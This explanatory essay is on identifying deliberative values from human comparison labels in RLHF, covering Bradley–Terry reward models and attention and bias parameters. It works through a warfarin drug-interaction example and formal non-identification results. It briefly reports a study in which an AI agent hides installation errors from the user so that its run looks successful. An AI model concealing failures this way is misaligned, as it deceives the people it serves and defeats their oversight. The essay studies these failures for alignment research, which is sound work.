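# Passive and active preference elicitation: what is needed to identify deliberative values from human comparisons

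## Comparisons, reward models and deliberative values

Preference elicitation means learning what people value by asking them questions or recording their choices. Economists and market researchers have long used it. AI developers now use it to train language models on qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or a story engaging. Usually, an evaluator reads a prompt and two answers, then picks the better answer. The record of that choice is called a comparison label.

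Elicitation is passive when a developer collects comparison labels without controlling the pairs, the conditions of judgment or the form of the reply. It is active when the developer controls at least one of these. The distinction matters because an evaluator's choice depends both on how much better one answer is and on how much of that difference the evaluator noticed. A developer who wants a model to follow people's considered judgment needs to know how much better the answer is, and cannot separate that from what the evaluator noticed using the choice alone.

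### From choices to scores

Comparison labels enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes its three stages. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers that people have written. Next they collect comparison labels and fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. Comparisons are useful because judging between two drafts is much easier than writing an ideal answer. Ideal answers are slow and expensive to write, and for tone or creativity there is no single correct one.

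The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt $x$ and answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, it assumes

$$P(A \text{ chosen over } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If $A$ scores 1 point more than $B$, evaluators choose $A$ with probability $\sigma(1)$, or about 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives an even split, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The Bradley–Terry model is simpler to state in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. The log odds of choosing $A$ over $B$ equal $A$'s score minus $B$'s. At 73%, for example, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which matches the 1-point difference in scores.

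Fitting a reward model reverses this calculation. The developer starts with the choices and looks for the scores that make them most probable, by maximizing the average of $\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$ over all the labels. The reward model is usually a language model whose last layer is replaced by one that outputs a single number. It can therefore score answers that no evaluator has seen, based on what chosen answers tend to have in common.

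Comparison labels do not determine the absolute level of the scores. Only differences enter the formula, so scores of 3 and 2 predict exactly the same choices as scores of 103 and 102. As Liu and colleagues point out, adding the same amount to every score leaves the fit unchanged. For a single prompt, this shift is harmless because every possible answer gains equally, so the ranking of the answers and the behavior that training favors stay the same. However, a developer cannot tell from a score whether an answer is acceptable in absolute terms. Lambert makes a related point about the labels in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, noting that the chosen answer is often just the better of the answers shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

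### The hurried choice and the considered one

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot what she can take for back pain. One answer, written fluently, opens with sympathy, suggests heat and gentle stretching, explains when back pain needs a doctor, and recommends ibuprofen, with food to protect the stomach. The other, written plainly, tells her to take paracetamol (acetaminophen) at the normal dose and to ask her pharmacist if the pain lasts more than a few days. The fluent answer is dangerous because ibuprofen combined with warfarin can cause serious bleeding. The rest of its advice is sound, and the remark about food makes the answer look careful.

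An evaluator with two minutes and no medical training may well prefer a fluent answer about drug interactions to a plain one, even if the same evaluator would prefer the plain one by a wide margin after half an hour with a reference work on the subject. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) builds a theory of comparison labels around this contrast. The theory's target is an answer's deliberative value, $R^*$, which is the evaluation a person would give after taking in all the relevant information under the intended criterion. The value gap, $\Delta$, is the difference in deliberative value between the two answers.

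In that definition, the "intended criterion" for the medical case is the patient's health, so an evaluator who graded bedside manner would be answering a different question, however long she thought about it. The definition also assumes that deliberation can reach a stable evaluation, which is open to doubt. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8*, a set of 2026 course slides, that preferences drift during labeling and depend on how a question is framed.

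Suppose the plain answer's deliberative value is 4 points higher than the fluent one's. If choices followed deliberative value through the Bradley–Terry formula, 98% of evaluators would choose the plain answer. If hurried evaluators instead split evenly, the reward model will learn to give the two answers equal scores. If 60% of them favor the fluent answer, it will learn to score that answer 0.4 higher, and the next stage of training will push the language model toward answers like it.

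In a second pair, both answers recommend paracetamol and one merely mentions the dose earlier. Evaluators split evenly here too, so the tallies look the same as for the warfarin pair, but this time equal scores are right. The second pair is a near-tie, meaning that the answers have almost the same deliberative value. The warfarin pair is a hidden difference, meaning that the gap in value is large but hard to notice. Xing argues that hidden differences matter more for AI safety, because evaluators short of time rely on what is quick to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence, and a subtly misleading answer can do well on all of these.

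### Identification and estimation

More labels would not distinguish the two cases, because the problem is one of identification rather than estimation. In econometrics, estimation means learning a quantity from a limited sample, while identification concerns what is possible with infinite data, as Schrimpf (2025) puts it in the lecture notes *Identification*.

Suppose a gardener wants to know how much extra water and fertilizer each contribute to her tomato harvest, but she has always given both to the same beds. With ten beds, she can roughly estimate their joint effect, and with ten thousand she can estimate it very well. She still cannot divide it between the two, because every division with the same total fits her harvests equally well. Schrimpf gives the algebraic version, in which two explanatory variables always move together and the data identify only their combined effect. To separate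 the effects, the gardener needs a different kind of data, from beds that get only the extra water.

Comparison labels work the same way. If the true choice rate for a pair is 73%, a sample of 100 evaluators will usually put it somewhere between 64% and 82%, which leaves the log odds anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.5. With 10,000 evaluators, the range narrows to between 0.95 and 1.05. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the log odds but doesn't separate the factors that produced them. Xing's account has three such factors: the value gap; an attention multiplier, $\beta$, for how strongly the gap affects the choice; and a default, $\eta$, which is a push toward one answer unrelated to its deliberative value, such as a habit of picking whichever comes first. Xing proves that the three cannot in general be separated using choice probabilities alone.

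Extra data help only when combined with an assumption. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of identification in econometrics, insists that identification always requires a model, even in a pure experiment. If a coin flip decides who receives a treatment, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the treatment's average effect. That conclusion depends on the coin flip having actually determined who was treated, which we cannot verify from the outcomes alone. Any method for recovering a value gap from human judgments will also rest on an assumption, and its results will be only as reliable as that assumption.

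### How developers collect preferences now

Companies keep much of how they collect preference data private. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He describes a trade run through specialist vendors, in which a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and might deliver weekly batches over six weeks. Buyers expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Companies also collect preferences directly from users of their products, through side-by-side answers or thumbs-up buttons.

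*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) documents a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA of just over 40,000 comparisons by more than 6,400 evaluators in 77 countries and regions. Evaluators needed a relevant degree to judge answers to science questions, and software engineering experience to judge answers to code questions. Three to five people independently judged each pair on a six-point scale, which ran from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better" and had no midpoint. They explained each judgment in one or two sentences, and could search the web but not use language models.

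For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, and they dropped the pair if even those three lay more than two points apart. They explained that such a pair was either too subjective or had aspects that evaluators missed. The first possibility is a dispute about what counts as better, and the second is close to a hidden difference. The two could not be distinguished from the ratings, so both kinds of pair were dropped. Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published data but were not used to train the reward model. The remaining ratings agree closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of the filtering. Agreement also would not reveal an error that every evaluator overlooked. If all of them missed the ibuprofen, the warfarin pair would pass the filter with a confident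 and wrong label.

Users are a cheaper source of labels. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes them as the best experts on answers to their own questions, though nobody controls the quality of their labels. The paper therefore uses a statistical method to infer each user's reliability from their behavior and filters the labels accordingly. The claim of expertise is plausible for matters of taste or purpose, but much weaker for the woman on warfarin, who asked because she did not know the answer.

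Developers also use language models as judges. This is easier to set up, but the labels then record a model's judgments instead of people's. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared human and model judgments of long answers with citations and found substantially different patterns. In some of the data, the model judges responded to superficial features such as an answer's length or the year of a cited work. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

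Many interfaces ask evaluators how much better the preferred answer is. According to Lambert, nearly everyone discards this detail before fitting the Bradley–Terry model and keeps only which answer was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

### Three meanings of "active"

Researchers use "active" to describe different departures from passive collection. In machine learning, it most often means choosing which pairs to ask about. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, describes a system that selects two answers to each prompt before requesting a judgment from a large language model standing in for human evaluators. Good selection reduces the number of labels needed and can direct effort to the comparisons that matter most for the final ranking, but it does not change how evaluators read each pair. Xing concludes that choosing queries cannot substitute for attention if it leaves attention unchanged.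 Putting the warfarin question to a thousand more hurried evaluators would only measure the same even split more precisely.

A developer can instead change the conditions under which people judge. Reversing the order of the two answers helps expose a default, because a preference for whichever comes first will switch to the other answer, while the value gap will not change. Giving evaluators more time, a reference work or a pointer to the relevant passage affects the attention multiplier. If evaluators split evenly on the warfarin pair but a large majority prefers one answer once they can look up drug interactions, the pair contained a hidden difference. If they still split evenly on the paracetamol pair with the same help, that is evidence of a near-tie, provided the help covered whatever mattered.

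The remaining option is to ask for a different kind of answer, such as a rating of strength, a written reason or an account of what the evaluator cares about. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), programmers compare two solutions to a Python problem, give a numerical preference and explain it in writing. The study also changes the conditions of judgment by telling them beforehand how the solutions differ, for instance that one has more comments. A strength rating is evidence of how large the evaluator perceives the gap to be, while a reason is evidence of what she noticed. If she prefers the fluent medical answer because it is "more thorough and reassuring", the developer has some evidence that she never considered the ibuprofen, but still has no measure of how much it should have counted.

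## Why choices alone cannot separate value from attention and bias

Xing's model adds two unknowns to the Bradley–Terry formula. For a pair of answers, let $\ell$ be the log odds of choosing the first over the second. Then

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta, \qquad \beta \ge 0.$$

The value gap $\Delta$ is positive when the first answer is better. The attention multiplier $\beta$ scales that gap, while the default $\eta$ does not depend on the gap. All three can differ from pair to pair. If $\beta = 1$ and $\eta = 0$ for every pair, the equation reduces to the Bradley–Terry model with deliberative values as the scores.

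In the warfarin example, the plain answer is better by 4 points. Suppose few evaluators notice the ibuprofen, so $\beta = 0.25$, and the fluent style biases them toward the other answer, so $\eta = -1$. The log odds of choosing the plain answer are then $-1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 0$, an even split. An evaluator who reads every word but doesn't know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin also has a low $\beta$ for this pair, so a low $\beta$ doesn't always mean carelessness.

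### Where the model comes from

The equation is motivated by rational inattention, a theory from economics in which attention takes effort and people use it where the benefit justifies that effort. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2015) applies the theory to choices among a few options. The decision maker does not know in advance how good each option is. She can investigate in any way she likes before choosing, but reducing her uncertainty always takes effort, so she stops when a better decision is no longer worth the effort.

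For an evaluator comparing two answers, let $\omega$ stand for the relevant facts, such as whether the recommended drug is safe for this patient. Before reading, she has beliefs about how likely each possible $\omega$ is. Her strategy is a set of probabilities $\pi(a \mid \omega)$, the chance that she chooses answer $a$ when the facts are $\omega$. Averaging over the facts gives $\bar\pi(a)$, the chance that she chooses $a$ before she has looked into anything. She picks the strategy that maximizes

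$$\mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)] - \kappa\, I(\omega; a).$$

Here $u(a,\omega)$ is the value of choosing $a$ under the intended criterion, and $\kappa$ is the value she gives up per unit of information. The mutual information $I(\omega;a)$ between the facts and her choice is zero if she chooses without regard to the facts, and grows as her choice tracks them more closely. Matějka and McKay motivate this penalty by imagining that she asks yes-or-no questions and gives up some value for each one.

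At the best strategy, she cannot gain by choosing either answer slightly more often in any state of the facts. Choosing $a$ more often when the facts are $\omega$ adds value $u(a,\omega)$, and it adds an information cost of $\kappa \log\big(\pi(a\mid\omega)/\bar\pi(a)\big)$, which rises as she departs from her usual habit. The difference between the two must be the same for both answers, since otherwise she could do better by shifting probability from one to the other. Setting the differences equal and rearranging gives

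$$\log\frac{\pi(1\mid\omega)}{\pi(2\mid\omega)} = \log\frac{\bar\pi(1)}{\bar\pi(2)} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\big(u(1,\omega) - u(2,\omega)\big).$$

This has the form $\eta + \beta\Delta$. The attention multiplier $\beta$ is $1/\kappa$, so she pays less attention when information is harder to acquire. The default $\eta$ is the log odds of her choice before she investigates.

Suppose an evaluator believes that in pairs like the warfarin one, the fluent answer is better by 4 points 64% of the time and the plain answer is better by 4 points 36% of the time. With $\kappa = 4$, her best strategy is to choose the fluent answer in 80% of such pairs. The plain answer's default log odds are therefore $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or about $-1.39$. When the plain answer is better, its log odds rise to $-1.39 + 1 = -0.39$, and she chooses it only 40% of the time. She wants the patient to be safe and knows how often fluent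 answers are better, yet she usually chooses wrongly in the dangerous cases because checking more carefully would take more effort than she expects it to be worth.

If checking took no effort, she would always choose the better answer. Matějka and McKay show that as information becomes harder to acquire, choices depend less on the actual payoffs and more on prior beliefs. In their theory, making checking easier can therefore change both the default and the attention multiplier.

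Xing describes the equation $\ell = \eta + \beta\Delta$ as "motivated by rather than derived from" this theory. It is a reduced form, meaning it summarizes how quantities are related without modeling the whole process behind them. The derivation covers one evaluator's choice given a particular set of facts, but a tally of labels mixes evaluators with different beliefs and information costs, and an average of logistic curves is not generally a logistic curve. Xing also lets $\eta$ absorb the effects of order and format, which the theory does not explain. The shape of the formula also depends on the information cost, and *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) shows that other cost functions lead to other standard models of choice. The equation still holds exactly in cases like the one above, where the evaluator does not know beforehand which facts apply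 and her best strategy gives both answers some chance of being chosen.

These gaps do not justify the labels, because any model that includes Xing's equation as a special case will be at least as ambiguous. Only a more restrictive model could be less ambiguous, and a developer would need a reason to believe its restrictions.

### Many explanations for one choice rate

If 60% of evaluators choose the first answer, the log odds are $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405$. Each row below reproduces that figure exactly.

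| Value gap $\Delta$ | Attention $\beta$ | Default $\eta$ | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 | The first answer is slightly better, and evaluators notice |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 | The first answer is much better, and evaluators mostly miss it |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.905 | The first answer is worse, but a default outweighs the gap |

A developer would want to respond differently in each case. If the gap is 0.405, choosing the wrong answer does little harm. If it is 4.05, training should strongly favor the first answer, and if it is −1, training should favor the second. But a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a score difference of 0.405 in all three cases.

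Xing's Proposition 3 extends this to any finite collection of comparisons. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the observed log odds of choosing answer $i$ over answer $j$. Assign the answers any values $v_i$ at all, and assign each pair any attention multiplier $\beta_{ij}$ that is not negative. Then set each pair's default to

$$\eta_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j).$$

Substituting this into the model gives $\eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j) = \ell_{ij}$, which is the observed value. The same holds for every pair, so the invented values fit all the choice rates exactly.

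Suppose 60% of evaluators choose $A$ over $B$, 60% choose $B$ over $C$, and 69% choose $A$ over $C$. These rates fit the natural reading that $A$ is best and $C$ worst, but they also fit the reverse ranking, with values of 0 for $A$, 1 for $B$ and 2 for $C$, if the attention multiplier $\beta$ is 1 for every pair and the defaults are 1.405, 1.405 and 2.81, respectively. A developer may find such large defaults implausible, but would need evidence from outside the labels to rule them out. Comparing more answers does not help, because each new pair adds one observed choice rate and two new unknowns. Comparing every pair among ten answers gives 45 choice rates, but there are 45 attention multipliers, 45 defaults and nine independent differences in value to estimate.

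Now suppose that a developer has somehow removed every default. The model becomes $\ell_{ij} = \beta_{ij}(v_i - v_j)$, and the attention multiplier that fits each pair is

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\ell_{ij}}{v_i - v_j}.$$

Since $\beta_{ij}$ cannot be negative, the answer that the majority chooses must now have the higher value. An even split still fits a value gap of any size, with $\beta_{ij} = 0$. Removing defaults therefore shows the direction of the gap wherever there is a majority, as long as the majorities do not form a cycle, but it does not show the size. Values of 2, 1 and 0 for $A$, $B$ and $C$ fit the choice rates above, and so do 100, 1 and 0, if evaluators missed nearly everything that sets $A$ apart. If $A$ were the only answer of the three that left out a dangerous drug, the second set might be closer to the truth.

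Even if attention is the same for every pair, choices alone cannot separate its level from the scale of the values. Matějka and McKay note that multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect on choices as dividing the cost of information by it. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows something similar for reward models that learn both an average score and a spread for each answer. Multiplying every average and every spread by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. The paper addresses this by adding information about how likely each individual answer is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds.

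### What a single label can reveal

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label is most informative about a difference in scores when evaluators are evenly split, because a small change in the difference then has its largest effect on the choice rate. Xing's Proposition 4 shows that this reasoning fails when attention varies. If $\beta = 0$ and $\eta = 0$, every evaluator in effect tosses a fair coin regardless of the answers, so the labels are maximally unpredictable but carry no information about value. A clear majority can also be uninformative about value. If $\beta = 0$ and $\eta = 1.39$, 80% of evaluators choose the first answer even if it is far worse.

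As attention falls from full to none, the information in a label falls faster than attention does. Suppose one answer is better by 4 points and a developer has no idea which. With $\beta = 1$ and no default, one label supplies about 0.87 of the one bit needed to settle the question. With $\beta = 0.1$, it supplies about 0.03 bits. In both cases, the developer would rate the two choices as equally likely before seeing the label, so the label's unpredictability does not reveal this thirtyfold difference. When attention is low, information is roughly proportional to $\beta^2$, so halving attention leaves about a quarter of the information.

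Fisher information describes the same loss from the standpoint of estimation. It measures how sharply the probability of a label responds to a small change in an unknown quantity, and a sharper response means that a good estimate needs fewer labels. If $q$ is the probability of choosing the first answer, and $\beta$ and $\eta$ are known, one label has Fisher information $\beta^2 q(1-q)$ about the value gap, which is never more than $\beta^2/4$. When all three quantities are unknown, Fisher information becomes a matrix:

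$$\mathcal{I}_{(\eta,\Delta,\beta)} = q(1-q)\begin{pmatrix}1\\ \beta\\ \Delta\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & \beta & \Delta\end{pmatrix}.$$

The unknowns affect the choice only through their combined total, $\ell$, so each row of this matrix is a multiple of $(1, \beta, \Delta)$ and the matrix has rank one. A developer would need rank three to estimate the three unknowns separately. In the middle row of the table, for example, $\Delta$ could rise from 4.05 to 5.05 while $\eta$ fell from 0 to −0.1, and evaluators would choose exactly as before.

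Collecting a thousand labels for the pair multiplies every entry of the matrix by a thousand but leaves its rank at one. A larger reward model does not help either. If it predicts evaluators' choices more accurately, it also reproduces more accurately the effects of what they missed and of their defaults. Restricting the unknowns would help. For instance, a developer might assume that every default comes from a preference for longer answers that is equally strong for all pairs. That would replace 45 unknown defaults with one unknown strength, but the labels could fit the assumption well even if it were false.

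Adding a prior, a statement of how plausible each explanation is before any data arrive, does not let the labels separate the two explanations in the first two rows of the table. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of two explanations by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. These two give the same probability to any particular set of labels, so that ratio is always 1. If the developer starts out thinking the small gap three times as likely as the large one, the odds will still be three to one after a million labels. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes this point about scientific theories with identical predictions, and adds that the choice between them makes no difference for prediction. The choice does matter for training an AI system, because a gap of 4 justifies giving up much more of other good qualities than a gap of 0.4.

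### How many labels low attention costs

In the most favorable case, there are no defaults and the developer already knows $\beta$. Enough labels will then show which answer is better. Suppose the value gap is either $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, and the developer accepts a probability of at most $\alpha$ of picking the wrong one. Xing's Proposition 6 gives a minimum for the number of labels $n$:

$$n \ge \frac{4(1-2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

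The proof compares the probability distributions of a single label under the two possibilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is at most $(\beta\delta)^2/2$. Divergences add across independent labels, so the total for $n$ labels is at most $n(\beta\delta)^2/2$. Pinsker's inequality implies that no test can keep its error at or below $\alpha$ unless this total is at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2$. Solving for $n$ gives the bound.

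For a gap of 1 point and a 5% error, the numerator is $4 \times 0.9^2 = 3.24$. With $\beta = 1$, the developer needs at least 4 labels. With $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum is 324, and with $\beta = 0.01$ it is 32,400. When attention falls tenfold, the minimum rises about a hundredfold. Practical methods need more labels than the minimum but follow the same pattern. A simple majority vote needs 11 labels when $\beta = 1$ and roughly 1,100 when $\beta = 0.1$. If $\beta = 0$, no number of labels is enough. Xing proves a related limit for learners that choose each query based on earlier answers.

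Defaults can make a large sample worse than a small one. The evaluator with beliefs about fluent answers chose the plain warfarin answer only 40% of the time. With ten such evaluators, the developer might be unsure which answer is better, but with a thousand, the developer would be almost certain that the fluent one is.

### When comparisons are enough

Much of the theory of reward learning supports a more hopeful conclusion. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) studied how much of a reward function unlimited data of different kinds would determine. They pointed out that a developer rarely needs to know the whole function. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if the same behavior is optimal under every reward function that fits the data.

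Skalse and colleagues consider an AI system that takes a series of actions. Each action earns a reward, and the rewards add up to a return, with later ones counting for less. Evaluators compare complete records of behavior, and their choices are assumed to follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to returns, with one fixed $\beta$ and no defaults. The choice rates for all possible pairs then determine the return of every record, up to a constant added to all of them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is because each choice rate corresponds to exactly one difference in return. Adding a constant does not change which policy, or rule for choosing actions, earns the highest return on average. The data therefore determine the best policy in that environment, even though they do not fully determine the reward for each step.

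If $\beta$ is uniform but unknown, the developer recovers the returns multiplied by an unknown positive number, and the best policy does not change. The scale does matter in RLHF, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty for diverging from the original language model.

This result depends on evaluators making mistakes, because the frequency of their mistakes reveals the distances between options. Perfectly consistent evaluators would reveal only the order. Suppose 60% of evaluators choose $A$ over $B$ and 73% choose $B$ over $C$, and an AI system must decide between producing $B$ for certain and taking an action that leads to $A$ or $C$ with equal probability. The order alone doesn't determine which is better. Under uniform attention with $\beta = 1$, $A$ is 0.4 points above $B$ and $C$ is 1 point below it, so the gamble is worth 0.3 points less than $B$ on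 average and the system should produce $B$.

But if attention to the comparison of $A$ and $B$ was only 0.1, $A$ is about 4 points above $B$ and the gamble is worth 1.5 points more, so the same choice rates now imply that the opposite action is better. Skalse and colleagues caution that their result relies "very heavily" on the precise structure of the noise and on infinite data. Xing's non-identification result does not contradict theirs, because Skalse and colleagues assume that errors become rarer as the gap grows, at the same rate for every pair, and that assumption fails for hidden differences.

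Lang and colleagues examine a different failure, in which evaluators cannot see everything that happened. In one of their examples, an AI agent installs software and redirects the error messages so the user never sees them. An evaluator who assumes that a clean log means a successful installation will prefer the run with the hidden error. Even with unlimited labels, standard RLHF then learns how good each run looks to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues prove that correctly modeling the evaluator's beliefs can sometimes fix this, but in other cases some ambiguity remains however many comparisons are collected.

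Economists have shown that choices can reveal both people's values and the effort attention requires, if the circumstances of choice vary in the right way. Wang (2026), in *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model*, studies workers deciding whether to take short paid tasks online. A worker sees the wage but has to spend effort working out how demanding the task would be for her. Wang uses variation in wages, which changes what a task is worth, and in the clarity of descriptions, which changes how much effort it takes to learn about the task. Both kinds of variation must be unrelated to workers' tastes, and some descriptions must be clear enough that learning about the task takes almost no effort.

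When workers can learn about a job with almost no effort, the share who accept at each wage shows the spread of their reservation wages, the lowest wages they would take. This spread reveals how much money matters to them relative to other features of the work. When learning takes substantial effort, the reservation wages implied by acceptance rates lie closer together, and Wang calculates the cost of information from the difference. Using data from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, Wang could then separate workers' dislike of the work from the effort of learning about it.

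The estimated model puts workers' average chance of accepting a task at 2.6%. If information were free, that chance would rise almost fivefold to 12.9%, but workers would still decline most of the time.

Passive comparison labels lack both kinds of variation. Developers have no equivalent of the wage, a known amount that they could add to the value of one answer, and evaluators never judge the same kind of pair when noticing the difference takes almost no effort. Wang also assumes that workers allocate their attention optimally, whereas Xing places no restrictions on the attention or default for each pair.

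### Values and irrationality

The same problem arises for human behavior in general. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behavior. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behavior has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

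Any reward function is compatible with any behavior. The proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behavior. In Xing's model, this corresponds to setting $\beta = 0$ and letting the default account for every choice. The behavior is equally consistent with a person who is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does at each moment, or one who is perfectly anti-rational and wants the opposite.

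Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not reliably identify their values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. By this measure, the extreme explanations are among the simplest, because a program can build them from the behavior itself with a few extra instructions. Reversing the signs of a sensible planner and its reward function also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite. These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short.

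Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is much more complicated. It would have to specify how strong each bias is in each situation and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behavior is irrational, and they may change their minds after hearing an argument.

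Xing's result applies Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to a narrower class of planners. The attention multiplier $\beta$ and the default together act as the planner, and deliberative value is the reward function. Because $\beta$ cannot be negative, the model excludes evaluators who choose an answer because it is worse, but unrestricted defaults still allow the true ranking to be the reverse of the observed one. If there are no defaults, choices show which answer in each pair has the higher value. If attention is also uniform, they show the relative sizes of the gaps in value, which is the case Skalse and colleagues analyze. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument covers far more kinds of behavior and addresses whether favoring simpler explanations would resolve the ambiguity, while Xing's result adds a measure of how much information each label loses.

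Armstrong and Mindermann hope that values can still be learned by combining enough data with a small number of normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People routinely infer what others want, and often agree about it, only because they share such assumptions. One candidate is that an evaluator's choice after she has looked up the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin is a better guide to her values than the choice she made before. Few people would dispute this assumption, but we could not infer it from a record of both choices, which would show only that she changed her mind.

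## What a reward model learns when attention varies

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives every answer a score, whether or not the model describes how evaluators choose. When attention varies from pair to pair, usually no set of scores can reproduce all the choice rates, so the fitted scores are a compromise among them. Xing shows that these scores can rank answers in the wrong order even when most evaluators choose correctly in every comparison.

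### The cycle test

The Bradley–Terry model treats log odds as differences between scores, so the log odds must add up along a chain of comparisons. If 60% of evaluators choose $A$ over $B$ and 60% choose $B$ over $C$, then under the model 69% must choose $A$ over $C$. The log odds around the loop from $A$ to $B$ to $C$ and back to $A$ then sum to $0.4 + 0.4 - 0.8 = 0$. If only 60% chose $A$ over $C$, the sum would be 0.4, and no scores would fit all three rates.

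Xing's Proposition 1 makes this a general test. Suppose the comparisons link all the answers and no choice is unanimous. Then scores can represent the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. If such scores exist, the sum is zero because each score in the loop is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can set one answer's score to 0 and find any other answer's score by adding up the log odds along a path between the two. All paths give the same total, so the scores are consistent.

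Uniform attention without defaults passes the test, with scores equal to the deliberative values multiplied by $\beta$. Uneven attention usually fails. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ have values of 2, 1 and 0, the loop sums to $\beta_{AB} + \beta_{BC} - 2\beta_{AC}$. This is zero only if $\beta_{AC}$ is exactly the average of $\beta_{AB}$ and $\beta_{BC}$, which nothing about how people read answers would ensure.

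Data can also pass when the fitted scores are wrong. Suppose evaluators consistently favor fluent writing, which adds a bonus $b_i$ to each answer, so that the default for a pair is $b_i - b_j$. The bonuses cancel around any loop, and scores of $\beta R^*_i + b_i$ fit perfectly when attention is uniform. In the warfarin example, let $\beta$ be 0.25 for every pair and let fluency be worth 2 points. The plain answer gains 1 point from its real advantage, but the dangerous answer gains 2 from its fluency, so a reward model that fits the data exactly scores the dangerous answer 1 point higher.

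The test cannot fail if a dataset contains only one pair of answers for each prompt, because there are no loops to check. Even when there are loops, the way a developer assembles the data can guarantee a pass. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources. For example, a developer could take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. An answer's score would then be the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's, and the model could fit the data exactly even though no person had judged any answers.

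### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Xing's example uses the same three values, 2, 1 and 0, and no defaults. Evaluators easily see that $B$ is better than $C$, but they mostly miss what makes $A$ better than either. The small positive number $\varepsilon$ sets the overall scale.

| Comparison | Value gap | Attention $\beta$ | Log odds | Difference in fitted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ over $B$ | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon/3$ |
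| $A$ over $C$ | 2 | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $8\varepsilon/3$ |
| $B$ over $C$ | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon/3$ |

All three log odds are positive, so the majority is right in every comparison. But around the loop the log odds sum to $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$, and no scores can match all three because score differences around a loop sum to zero.

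To find what the reward model learns instead, we can use the fact that the logistic curve is almost straight near an even split. Maximizing the likelihood is then nearly the same as choosing scores that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \rho_{ij}\,\big(\ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j)\big)^2,$$

where $\rho_{ij}$ is the share of all comparisons that are between $i$ and $j$. Geometrically, this is a weighted projection, meaning that it finds the point closest to the observed log odds among all the patterns that scores can produce.

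Let the three pairs be equally common and set $r_C = 0$. Setting the derivatives for $r_A$ and $r_B$ to zero gives

$$2r_A - r_B = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2r_B - r_A = 4\varepsilon,$$

and the solution is $r_A = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $r_B = 10\varepsilon/3$. The reward model therefore ranks $B$ first, although $A$ is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons. Each fitted difference misses the observed log odds by $5\varepsilon/3$, because the fit spreads the loop's total of $5\varepsilon$ evenly over the three pairs.

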